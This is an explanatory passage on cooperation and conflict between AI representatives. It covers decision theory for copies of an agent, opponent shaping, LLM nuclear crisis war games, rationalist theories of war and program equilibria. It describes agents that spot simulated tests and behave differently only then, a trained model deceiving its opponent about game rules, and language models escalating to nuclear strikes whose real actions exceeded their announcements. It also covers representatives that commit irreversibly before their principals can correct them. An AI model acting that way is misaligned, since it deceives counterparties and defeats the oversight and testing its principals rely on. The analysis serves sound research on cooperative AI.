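When a representative meets a copy or near-copy of itself, it can reason about what to do in two ways. One is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would be most glad to learn it had taken. Suppose the agent thinks the other will make the same choice as it does with probability p. Its expected payoff is 3p if it cooperates and p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p, if it defects, so cooperating is better if p is above 2/3.

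Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes. One agent's choice does not cause the other's, however similar the agents are, so defection is still the dominant choice. Two causal reasoners will therefore both defect, even if they are exact copies.

Philosophers have disagreed about this conflict since Robert Nozick drew attention to it in 1969, and their work gives developers little help in building an agent that reasons either way. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite one result in which a common type of learning algorithm behaved more like a causal reasoner, and several methods that lead to evidential behaviour. They leave open whether such methods would work in complicated situations where the two sides have different roles.

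If near-copies represent different principals, and one principal knows that the others' representatives cooperate with anything similar to themselves, that principal can gain by secretly altering its own representative to defect. Agents that can read each other's programs could check for such alterations, but Conitzer called that idea very theoretical and probably brittle in his 2023 talk.

### Not knowing whether one is a simulation

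Copying also lets others test an agent without its knowledge. In the trust game, player 1 can send $10 to player 2. The money triples, so player 2 receives $30 and can return any amount. If player 2 returns $15, player 1 gains $5 and player 2 gains $15. But a selfish player 2 would return nothing, so a player 1 who foresees this sends nothing. People in experiments generally send and return money, perhaps because they think it wrong to keep everything or worry about how others will judge them.

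Now suppose that player 1 first simulates player 2, and sends the real $10 only if the simulated player returns $15. When player 2 finds itself with $30, it cannot tell whether it is the real player or the simulation. Suppose it cares only about real money and expects its other self to return $15. Returning $15 then leaves the real player 2 with $15 in either case. Keeping all $30 leaves the real player 2 with $30 if it is real, but with nothing if it is the simulation, because player 1 then never sends the $10. If q is the probability that it is the simulation, keeping everything is worth $30 × (1 − q) on average, so returning $15 is better if q is above one half.

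With one simulation for every real deal, q would naturally be about one half, and more simulations would raise it. But philosophers disagree about how to assign such probabilities. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of a car whose AI takes over in emergencies and keeps no memory of them. Half of all drivers are good and cause one emergency, and the other half are bad and cause two. Each time the AI takes over, it must estimate the probability that its driver is good. Some philosophers answer 1/2, since half of drivers are good. Others answer 1/3, since only one emergency in three involves a good driver. To a first approximation, an agent that answers 1/3 makes good decisions if it reasons causally, and one that answers 1/2 makes good decisions if it reasons evidentially. A designer therefore has to choose the agent's way of assigning probabilities and its way of reasoning together.

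This approach works only if player 1 can run player 2 accurately and player 2 cannot recognise the test. Conitzer and Oesterheld refer to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official tests and reduced emissions only then. A representative that could tell when it was being simulated would return the money in the simulation and keep it in reality.

### Many good equilibria

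Several of these methods make good equilibria possible, but they don't ensure that the players reach the same one. Folk theorems describe what sufficiently patient players can sustain in repeated games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always secure at least 1 per round by defecting. Sufficiently patient players can then sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both more than 1 as an equilibrium, by threatening permanent defection.

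Suppose player A aims for a plan in which both cooperate, except that A alone defects in every fourth round. A would average 3.25 per round and B 2.25, so even B would do much better than under constant defection. But B is using grim trigger and expects cooperation in every round. When A defects as planned in the fourth round, B sees a breach and defects from then on, which A also sees as a breach. They end up with 1 per round because each player was following its part of a different good equilibrium.

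Conitzer and Oesterheld call equilibrium selection important and understudied. AI research has mostly tried to find some equilibrium, partly because any equilibrium will do in two-player zero-sum games. Finding the best equilibrium is also computationally harder. A developer that controls both agents can give them the same plan. Developers who serve different principals would have to agree on one, even though each plan favours someone and the developers may disagree about what is fair.

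### Why learning systems drift towards defection

Researchers usually train agents by reinforcement learning without choosing an equilibrium for them. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of simple agents on an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. After training, ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round, which means they defected almost constantly.

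Ordinary learners, which this literature calls naive, treat the other player as a fixed part of their surroundings. Both learners start out acting more or less at random, so neither responds much to what the other did in the last round. Defecting against such a partner brings a higher immediate reward, and cooperating brings no later reward, so both learners move towards defection. Each might have taught the other to cooperate by rewarding its cooperation, but a naive learner does not take into account that its behaviour affects what the other learns.

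Agents that learn in ordinary ways often drift toward defection, but not always. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports simulations of Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of how good each action is. Pairs of Q-learners settled on defection only when the gain from cooperation was small. When it was large, they cooperated much of the time, in cycles. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) gives conditions under which two Q-learners that start out always defecting learn to cooperate. The proof assumes that they learn through self-play.

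### LOLA and opponent shaping

Foerster and colleagues proposed a method, known as LOLA after their paper's title, in which an agent takes the other's learning into account. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the numbers that determine how agents 1 and 2 behave, and let V₁ be agent 1's expected total payoff. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

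where Δθ₂ is the next learning step that it expects agent 2 to take. That step depends on θ₁, because what agent 2 learns depends on how agent 1 treats it. If agent 1 answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, agent 2's next step will be towards cooperation, which benefits agent 1. The general name for this approach is opponent shaping.

Across 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation. They behaved consistently with tit for tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for pairs of naive learners. In a separate test, two naive learners got −1.99 each and two LOLA agents got −1.04 each. When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the naive learner got −1.54. A principal would do better with a LOLA agent whichever kind the other side used, and the switch would help the other side too. This is encouraging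 because the dominant choice in the original game hurt everybody.

But LOLA has practical weaknesses. A basic LOLA agent needs to see the other agent's internal numbers, which a rival firm is unlikely to share. When the agents had to estimate these numbers from behaviour in a simple video game about collecting coins, they still cooperated, but less reliably. Each LOLA agent also assumes that the other is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt. The results also depend on how large a learning step each agent expects from the other. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), pairs always defected when this assumed step was far too small, and almost always cooperated when it was about three times the real one.

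### How mutual extortion can become cooperation

LOLA accounts for only one step of the other agent's learning. Later methods, starting with M-FOS in 2022, treat the other agent's whole course of learning as one long game and train the shaping agent to do well over all of it. They don't need an explicit model of how the other agent learns.

The most profitable use of this ability against a naive learner is extortion, in which the shaper makes cooperation worthwhile for the learner but keeps most of the gain. So it is surprising that two shapers often end up cooperating. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. Training against naive learners teaches an agent to extort, which moves it away from constant defection. When two such agents meet, each gets the other to cooperate more.

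Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this can happen without special shaping methods. They trained small sequence models, networks that choose each action from the history so far. Each model played half its games against another learning model and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. To do well against such varied partners, the models had to work out within each game who they were facing and adapt. This made them vulnerable to extortion by each other, and they came to cooperate. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told the models who they were playing, the models defected.

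Weis and colleagues see their result as a practical route to cooperation, because large language models already train on varied material and adapt to what they read. But they tested only small networks playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. The result also depends on a well-chosen mix of training partners, which competing developers may have no reason to provide.

### Shaping language models

Language models learn a lot about human cooperation from text, but this does not seem to protect them from the drift. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families by ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of them became greedy. In one of their games, Trust-and-Split, each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players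 exchange messages and then propose how to divide the coins. Over many rounds, both do best if they are honest and always give the coins to whoever values them more. After ordinary training, the models told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins.

Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a shaping method from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). It adds a term to the usual learning signal. The term reinforces actions that also help the other agent when the learning agent has recently done better than expected, and discourages them when it has done worse. Pairs trained this way averaged 41.6 points per round in Trust-and-Split, compared with 27.5 for the greedy models. When a model trained this way played a greedy model, it got 26.2 and the greedy model got 30.0. Models trained to maximise the two players' total payoff were easily exploited, getting 17.5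 to the greedy model's 50.6.

They also trained a new model against an opponent that did not learn. When the opponent was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly, the new model learned to exploit it. The new model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The new model learned to cooperate when its opponent was a model trained with Advantage Alignment.

This is the best evidence so far that shaping can make language models both cooperative and hard to exploit, but it is fragile. Two of the eight training runs with the main model, Qwen 2.5, still ended in greedy play. All three runs with another model, Olmo 3, broke down under the same settings and produced malformed text. Some of the method's success may also come from a strong initial bias towards cooperation, which *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives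 as one reason the method was effective in a climate investment game. Training also requires knowing the other agent's payoffs, which is easy in a laboratory but hard when the two agents belong to competitors.

Shaping can also be purely exploitative. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained a small Google model to shape a naive copy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The shaper averaged 3.96 points per round out of a possible 4, while its opponent got 0.10, far below the 1 point each that two naive learners got by defecting. In the Stag Hunt, where both players prefer the same equilibrium, the method helped both. Without a shaper, 90% of runs ended with both players hunting hare, and the average score was 1.30. With a shaper, both consistently learned to hunt stag and got about 3.96. Whether shaping helps or harms the opponent depends on the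 game and on what the shaper's payoff rewards.

Some of the newest work tries to do without access to the other agent. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to decide how an agent should change its behaviour after each match. Once deployed, the network uses only that agent's own experience and payoffs. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents with this rule both cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. Against a naive learner, the agent cooperated in 16.4% of rounds by the end, while the learner cooperated in 92.9%. When the agent used its final strategy from the start, the learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The gradual change in the agent's behaviour had led the learner to cooperate.

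A principal whose representative keeps learning from its dealings therefore has reason to worry about shapers, and perhaps to get one of its own. Doing so could lead both sides to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But in Lee and colleagues' Chicken tournament, two older shaping methods, trained mainly to exploit naive learners, kept driving straight ahead. The new agent did not give way, and most of their games ended in a crash.

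## Simulated nuclear crises and the causes of failed bargaining

Simple games like Chicken leave out much of what happens between real rivals, such as bluffs, accidents and deadlines. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, included all three in a simulation where language models led two nuclear-armed states through a crisis. In nearly every game, at least one side crossed Payne's threshold for nuclear use, and no model ever made a concession. The game's rules partly explain this result.

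### The rules

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. One state had better technology and more nuclear warheads, while the other had a much larger army and a leader with a reputation for unpredictability.

Each turn, a model assessed the crisis and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an action, and chose the action it would really take, which could be different. Both sides moved at once, and neither saw the other's announcement until the turn was over. An announcement could therefore build or damage a reputation, but it couldn't help the two sides coordinate their current moves.

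The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven applied diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten were nuclear. Each action had a number that the models could not see, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. A nuclear test or remote detonation, meant as a demonstration, had the number 250. The lowest-numbered action that used a nuclear weapon against the enemy was a strike on a military target, at 450. After each turn, territory generally moved towards the side whose action had the higher number, and more of it moved when the gap between the two numbers was bigger. A side that got five points ahead won outright.

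Payne also added accidents to the game. When a model chose a nuclear action, even a warning, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident.

### How far the models escalated

The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached a given level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
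|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warning (125 or above) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear strike (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 in 95% of games and 850 in 76%. Payne describes the 95% as games with tactical nuclear use. That figure may be too high, because the actions at 850 and 950 are threats, and a model could choose one without having used a nuclear weapon against the enemy.

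Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and raised the figures further. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that accidents could only make an action more aggressive. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two were accidents after GPT-5.2 had chosen actions at 950 and 725. The critique also pointed out that no model took actions at 450 or above in more than 11% of its moves, which gives a very different impression from the figure of 95% of games.

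Accidents cannot explain the lack of concessions. The models never chose any of the eight possible concessions, and they returned their forces to the starting positions only 45 times, in 6.9% of all choices. They sometimes moved to a less violent level, but without giving anything up. Only 27% of the 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that") led the opponent to de-escalate on the next turn.

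GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Nine games were open-ended, and the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point would win. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and reached 450 in only 17% of its open-ended games overall. With a deadline, it reached 450 every time and won six games out of eight. In one of those six, Claude was far ahead on the second-to-last turn and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking, because an earlier nuclear threat had come to nothing. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

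Models did not reliably show restraint when playing against copies of themselves. The game between two copies of Claude escalated to nuclear use by the fourth turn and was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond a nuclear warning. Payne suggests that Claude's copies escalated quickly because each treated the other's threats as credible. But each model played only one such game, and each pair of copies faced a different scenario, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the scenario.

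### What the rules rewarded

Payne suggests that the models made no concessions because training may have taught them to escalate but not to give in, or because they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may be a simpler explanation, since a concession lost territory unless the other side conceded even more, and the models could not propose dividing it. The only action that included a ceasefire proposal also counted as a concession.

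The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, each leader was told that backing down would make allies defect. In another, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. Two of the three strategic nuclear wars happened in that scenario. In a third, the models were told that they had to consider all options because the nation's survival was at stake. These warnings were part of the task, so the results are weak evidence of what the models would do under other instructions. The last two scenarios also had deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

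The game was zero-sum over territory, and the two sides had almost nothing to gain together except avoiding an all-out nuclear exchange. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether language models can find a deal that suits both sides. They do show that these models would choose nuclear strikes in a game that rewarded such strikes, and that a model's restraint in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Anyone testing an AI representative would have reason to vary the deadline.

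### Earlier simulations with room for cooperation

An earlier experiment gave the models more chances to cooperate. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight nations over 14 turns. The 27 possible actions included trade agreements and disarmament as well as cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and the nations could send each other private messages. In each run, the same model played all eight nations. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

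Each nation's actions received scores ranging from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at first, even when the scenario began without an incident, and none showed a statistically significant fall in its score over the simulation. Among the models with safety training, GPT-3.5 escalated most, with its average score rising from about 10 to 26 in the scenario without an incident. Most of the other rises over the simulation were not statistically significant.

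GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear strike. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so in about 0.1–0.2% of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7%. Every model built up its military, although disarming would have improved a nation's political stability. This arms race is closer to a social dilemma than Payne's contest over territory is, because the nations had other ways to do well.

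Payne's games used newer models, but they also had different rules, fewer players and more threatening scenarios, so their much higher rate of nuclear strikes doesn't show that newer models are more warlike. A designer can also write caution into the instructions. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives in a crisis near Svalbard, and the prompt required it to weigh the risk of escalation each turn.

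Neither Payne nor Rivera and colleagues had people play the same game, so their figures don't show whether human players would have done better. Payne cites a 2024 comparison in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the crisis. His own findings had not been peer reviewed when Live Science covered them in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. He warns that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every result, and that newer versions of the models may behave differently.

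A simulation can reveal behaviour a designer did not expect, such as GPT-5.2's change under a deadline, but it cannot give the probability of a real nuclear strike. Real governments have advisers, secret intelligence and much more to lose, and a model would more likely advise a leader than decide alone.

### Why rivals fight when a deal would suit both

Unlike Payne's game, real wars destroy lives and property, so the two sides together end up with less than they had to divide. If both could foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree on a similar division without fighting and avoid these losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to do this.

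Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, B wins it otherwise, and each side loses 10 from the fighting. On average, war leaves A with 50 (60 minus 10) and B with 30 (40 minus 10). Both therefore do better than war with any split that gives A between 50 and 70, since B then gets more than 30.

This bargaining range is 20 wide, the same as the two sides' costs added together. Changing A's chance of winning moves the range but doesn't close it. Stronger parties get better deals, but differences in strength alone don't cause wars. The same arithmetic applies to a lawsuit, with legal fees in place of the costs of war. The arithmetic assumes that the prize can be divided and that neither side enjoys taking risks.

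Fearon found two main reasons why rational states might still fight. They may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal.

In 2020, Jesse Clifton applied theories of this kind to AI in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing large-scale suffering. The agenda proposes research on technical and political ways to avoid conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society, drawing on fields including international relations, game theory and machine learning. The stakes are much higher than in a failed sale, but bargaining can fail for the same reasons.

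### Private information

Now suppose that A believes its chance of winning is 80%, while B puts A's chance at 50%. A expects 70 from war (80 minus 10), so it will accept no less than 70. B expects 40 (50 minus 10), so it will let A have at most 60. No deal satisfies both, because their estimates differ by 30 percentage points and the combined costs of war are only 20.

Sharing what they know could help the two sides avoid a war, but each can have a good reason to keep secrets. If A has a secret weapon and tells B about it, B might lower its demands. But A would also gain by claiming to have a weapon if it had none, so B has little reason to believe the claim. A could prove it by showing the weapon, but B might then find a defence against it.

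A side's willingness to bear the costs of war can also be private. Suppose both sides agree that A has a 60% chance of winning, but B doesn't know whether war would cost A 10 or only 2. A will accept 50 if war would cost it 10, but will hold out for 58 if war would cost it 2. B can make one final offer. Offering 58 leaves B with a certain 42, while offering 50 leaves B with 50 if A accepts but only 30 if A fights. The lower offer is better for B on average as long as B thinks there is less than a 40% chance that war would cost A only 2. B would then take a calculated risk by offering 50, and war would sometimes follow.

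Payne's models often misjudged each other's resolve in this way, and they had reason to mislead. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At nuclear levels, its actions usually went beyond what it had announced. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, although the instructions had suggested considering this. Doing so might not have helped, because a model that had escalated on purpose could have made the same claim.

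### Promises that cannot be trusted

Two sides that agree about everything may still fight if one can't trust the other to keep a deal. Suppose the prize yields 10 a year for ten years, and whoever wins a war keeps all the remaining income. A has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but it is building a weapon that will make its victory certain from next year. Fighting still costs each side 10.

B still gets 30 on average from fighting now. If it waits, A can give it at most this year's 10. From next year, A could take the remaining 90 by force and lose 10 in the fighting, so it will accept no less than 80, which leaves B at most 10. Waiting brings B at most 20, so it attacks now. A would promise B 40 over the ten years to prevent the attack, since A would then keep 60 instead of the 50 it expects from war, but nothing would make A keep that promise once it has the weapon.

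The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argued that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several apparently different causes of war, including the advantage of striking first. If A's chance of winning a prize worth 100 is 75% when A attacks first and 45% when B does, and each side loses 10 by fighting, then A can expect 65 from striking first and B can expect 45. These add up to 110, so no division of the prize gives both sides enough to make them willing to wait.

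Fearon thought that a prize that can't be divided, such as a throne, might also rule out a deal. Powell replied that there is still a deal both sides prefer to war. A and B could draw lots, with A having a 60% chance of winning. The draw would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is 10 more for each than war. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing, and it could still get 30 on average by fighting. The obstacle is again that B has no reason to keep its promise, in this case to accept the result.

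Companies can often ask a court to enforce a promise, but states usually can't, because no authority stands above them. AI systems that represent companies may therefore suffer less from this problem, at least where a court can tell what a system promised and whether it complied. Rapid progress in AI could make the problem worse between states if it shifted military power quickly.

### Incompatible commitments

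A credible commitment would have solved the problem of the new weapon, but commitments can also cause a war that neither side wanted if both sides make them hastily.

In the original example, A could do well by binding itself to fight unless it gets at least 65. If B learns of this in time, it will accept 35, since war would bring it only 30. B could likewise bind itself to fight unless it gets at least 45, and A would accept the remaining 55. Either commitment would work if it came first and the other side saw it. If both sides commit at the same time, they have to fight, because their demands add up to 110 and the prize is only 100.

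The chance to commit first gives both sides a reason to hurry. A side that stops to find out what the other is doing may have to accept whatever is left. People bind themselves slowly, through parliaments, public speeches or contracts, so the other side usually has some warning. An AI representative might bind itself in a moment, before it has learned much about its opponent.

One safeguard is a commitment with an exception, such as "I will demand 65 unless you had already committed yourself when I made this demand." This works only if each side can check what the other has done and when. Principals could also prepare for failure through safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to their representatives' instructions that leave no principal worse off.

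### Different ideas of fairness

Besides haste, two sides might insist on different deals because each sincerely thinks its own proposal is the fair one. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) call this normative disagreement, or disagreement about the principle for choosing among outcomes that benefit both sides. They describe each principle as a welfare function, a rule that turns all the parties' payoffs into a single score.

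For example, two companies need to agree on a technical standard. The first would earn company A 10 million dollars and company B 3 million. The second would earn them 5 million each. A's representative prefers the first standard because the companies' total earnings would be 13 million instead of 10 million. B's representative prefers the second because the least either company would earn is 5 million instead of 3 million. If neither representative gives way, there is no agreement and both companies earn nothing.

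The representatives in this example have no private information and agree on every number, so exchanging more facts would not settle the question. Both might also keep any promise they made. Two representatives that add up the earnings would agree on the first standard, and two that protect the worse-off company would agree on the second. A representative can therefore cooperate perfectly with others that share its principle and fail with one that follows a different principle. A developer who tests a system only against copies of itself would not discover this.

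The problem arises when the parties' positions are unequal, as they are in most commercial and political bargaining. Stastny and colleagues note that it does not arise in simple social dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both principles favour mutual cooperation. It is a special case of the equilibrium selection problem, made harder because each side may regard giving way as accepting an injustice.

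A representative could accept any reasonable principle that the other side proposes. That would avoid many failures, but an opponent that expected this could propose whichever principle benefited it most. Some stubbornness protects the principal from this, though it can also prevent a deal.

### Whether capable systems would avoid conflict unaided

A serious objection to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda is that highly capable AI systems would have strong reason to avoid war, because it wastes resources. They might prove what they know without revealing anything else, or inspect each other's code to make sure that promises are binding. It seems odd to expect systems that are better than people at everything else to be worse at avoiding war. If so, researchers could concentrate on making each system do what its principal wants, and leave the bargaining to the systems.

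The objection is partly right. If both sides can disclose what they know and make credible commitments, the wars over the secret weapon and the new weapon need not happen. But systems may become able to do serious damage before they have reliable tools for disclosure and commitment. Using such tools early can also be risky, because a side that opens its code to inspection may expose weaknesses, and one that limits its own options first may find that the other doesn't follow. Checking what a very complex system will do can be extremely hard, and a system clever enough to do it may face an opponent that is just as hard to predict.

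Disclosure and commitment also don't remove every cause of conflict. Two systems that can commit themselves perfectly can still make incompatible commitments, and if they do so early enough, becoming more intelligent later will not help. They may also want conflict. In the dispute over the prize of 100, if each side values a loss to the other half as much as an equal gain to itself, the range of deals that both prefer to war narrows from 50–70 to about 57–63. If each values the other's loss as much as its own gain, the range shrinks to a single point, 60, where a deal is no better than war for either side. Their interests are then completely opposed, as they nearly were in Payne's game, so more intelligence would not help them find a deal that both prefer.

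Current models can recognise a danger and still fail to avoid it. In the game between two copies of Claude, one copy wrote that the two states were in an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral". In the same turn, it chose to launch several tactical nuclear strikes, reasoning that backing down would show rivals that pressure worked. This example is only modest evidence against the objection, because the rules encouraged that choice and much more capable systems might reason differently.

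Making each system loyal to its principal would prevent some conflicts, since few principals would want a ruinous war. But a loyal system might make an irreversible commitment before its principal had thought through the consequences. It might also misunderstand how much risk its principal would accept, when the principal could no longer correct it. If developers fail to make a system loyal, they might still be able to make it less spiteful, for example by avoiding training that rewards it for harming others.

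Most of the disagreement is about how likely these failures are, and nobody has a good estimate. Their likelihood probably depends on whether methods for disclosure and commitment mature before AI systems start making decisions that people can't reverse.

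## Agents that can read each other's programs

Many of the failures described so far happen because one side can't rely on the other's promise. Open-source game theory studies a possible remedy, letting each representative read the other's code before it acts. In theory, this makes cooperation possible even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds that each have a final $10,000 to spend. Both value work against global warming at 2 points per dollar, whoever pays for it. Each also values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 points per dollar, but doesn't care about the other town's streets. Each fund gets 40,000 points if both pay for climate work, and 30,000 if both clean their own streets. If only one pays for climate work, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both funds clean their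 streets. But if an AI system managed each fund and donors insisted on seeing its code, each system could make its donation depend on what the other's code would do.

### A game between programs

In a program game, each principal submits a program. Each program receives the text of the other and returns an action, such as cooperating or defecting, and the principals get the payoffs for those two actions. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither principal would gain by changing only their own program. The term comes from a 2004 paper by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz.

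A program can make its own cooperation depend on the other's code, so that the other principal gains by submitting a program that cooperates. This is more useful than predicting the other's action and choosing the best reply. A program that did that would do badly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is the best reply to both actions. The prediction may also be impossible to make by running the other program. If both programs start this way, A runs B, which runs A, and neither ever finishes.

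### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. The economist Preston McAfee described a program like this in 1984.

If both principals submit it, each gets 3. If A's principal switches to any other program, B's program finds a difference and defects. A then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, so switching leaves A worse off. The same is true for B. These programs only have to compare texts, so unlike the copies in the 2023 agenda, they don't need a theory of how to reason about similar agents.

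Tennenholtz proved that, in many other games, programs like this can sustain any payoffs that the players can reach by choosing independently, provided that each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to keep its payoff down. Reading each other's code does not guarantee a good outcome, however. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since no program can get more than 1 against a program that always defects.

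This program is fragile because a single extra space in the text ends cooperation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that slightly different versions written in different communities will defect against each other. The two charitable funds would probably have this problem, because each system may need code for its own fund's causes.

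### Cooperating after finding a proof

A more robust program would examine what its opponent will do, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues published a program that looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. The program cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Such proofs can exist because a program's behaviour follows from its code, much as a theorem follows from axioms.

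It is not obvious what two of these programs will do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so one might expect both searches to fail. In fact they both cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It says that if one can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", one can also prove the statement itself. The argument goes as follows:

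1. Take the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If this statement has a proof, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates. Each then cooperates, so the statement is true.
3. Step 2 relies only on the programs' code, so one can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that two such programs still cooperate if they check only proofs up to a certain length, such as a million characters, as long as that limit is high enough.

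These programs are also safe from exploitation. If the proof system proves only true statements, then whenever a program proves that its opponent will cooperate, the opponent does cooperate. An opponent gets 3 if the program can prove that the opponent will cooperate, and at most 1 otherwise, so submitting the same program is a best reply.

Small changes to the program can prevent mutual cooperation. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied the program's mirror image, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, although their rule sounds more generous, because the same argument now proves that both defect. Against the original program, the mirror image cooperates and gets 0, while the original defects and gets 4. This follows because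 swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions. The original never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

### Simulating the opponent

Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. Running the network is much easier. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program called ϵGroundedFairBot that relies on this. With a small probability ϵ, it cooperates without examining its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

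Suppose that two copies, A and B, meet and ϵ is 1%. Program A has a 1% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it simulates B, which also has a 1% chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise simulates A, and so on. Each new simulation has a 1% chance of being the last, so the chain contains 100 programs on average, the chance that it contains more than 500 is below 1%, and the probability that it goes on forever is zero. The last program cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on back up the chain until A cooperates. The same happens when B runs.

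To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose an opponent cooperates with probability p whenever it plays against ϵGroundedFairBot. The bot then cooperates with probability ϵ + (1 − ϵ)p. At the standard payoffs, mutual defection gives the opponent 1. Cooperating always costs it 1 point, and the bot's cooperation always gains it 3. Its expected payoff is therefore

1 − p + 3[ϵ + (1 − ϵ)p] = 1 + 3ϵ + (2 − 3ϵ)p.

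If ϵ is below 2/3, the number multiplying p is positive, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it 3. Always defecting would earn it only 1.03 if ϵ were 1%, but 3.4 if ϵ were 80%, because the bot would then usually cooperate whatever the opponent did.

A large ϵ saves a lot of computing but makes the bot easier to exploit. When ϵ is 50%, the chain contains only two programs on average, but a program that always defects gets 2.5 while the bot gets 0.5. When ϵ is 1%, the bot gets 0.99 against such a program, barely less than it would get by defecting.

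### When the programs have different designs

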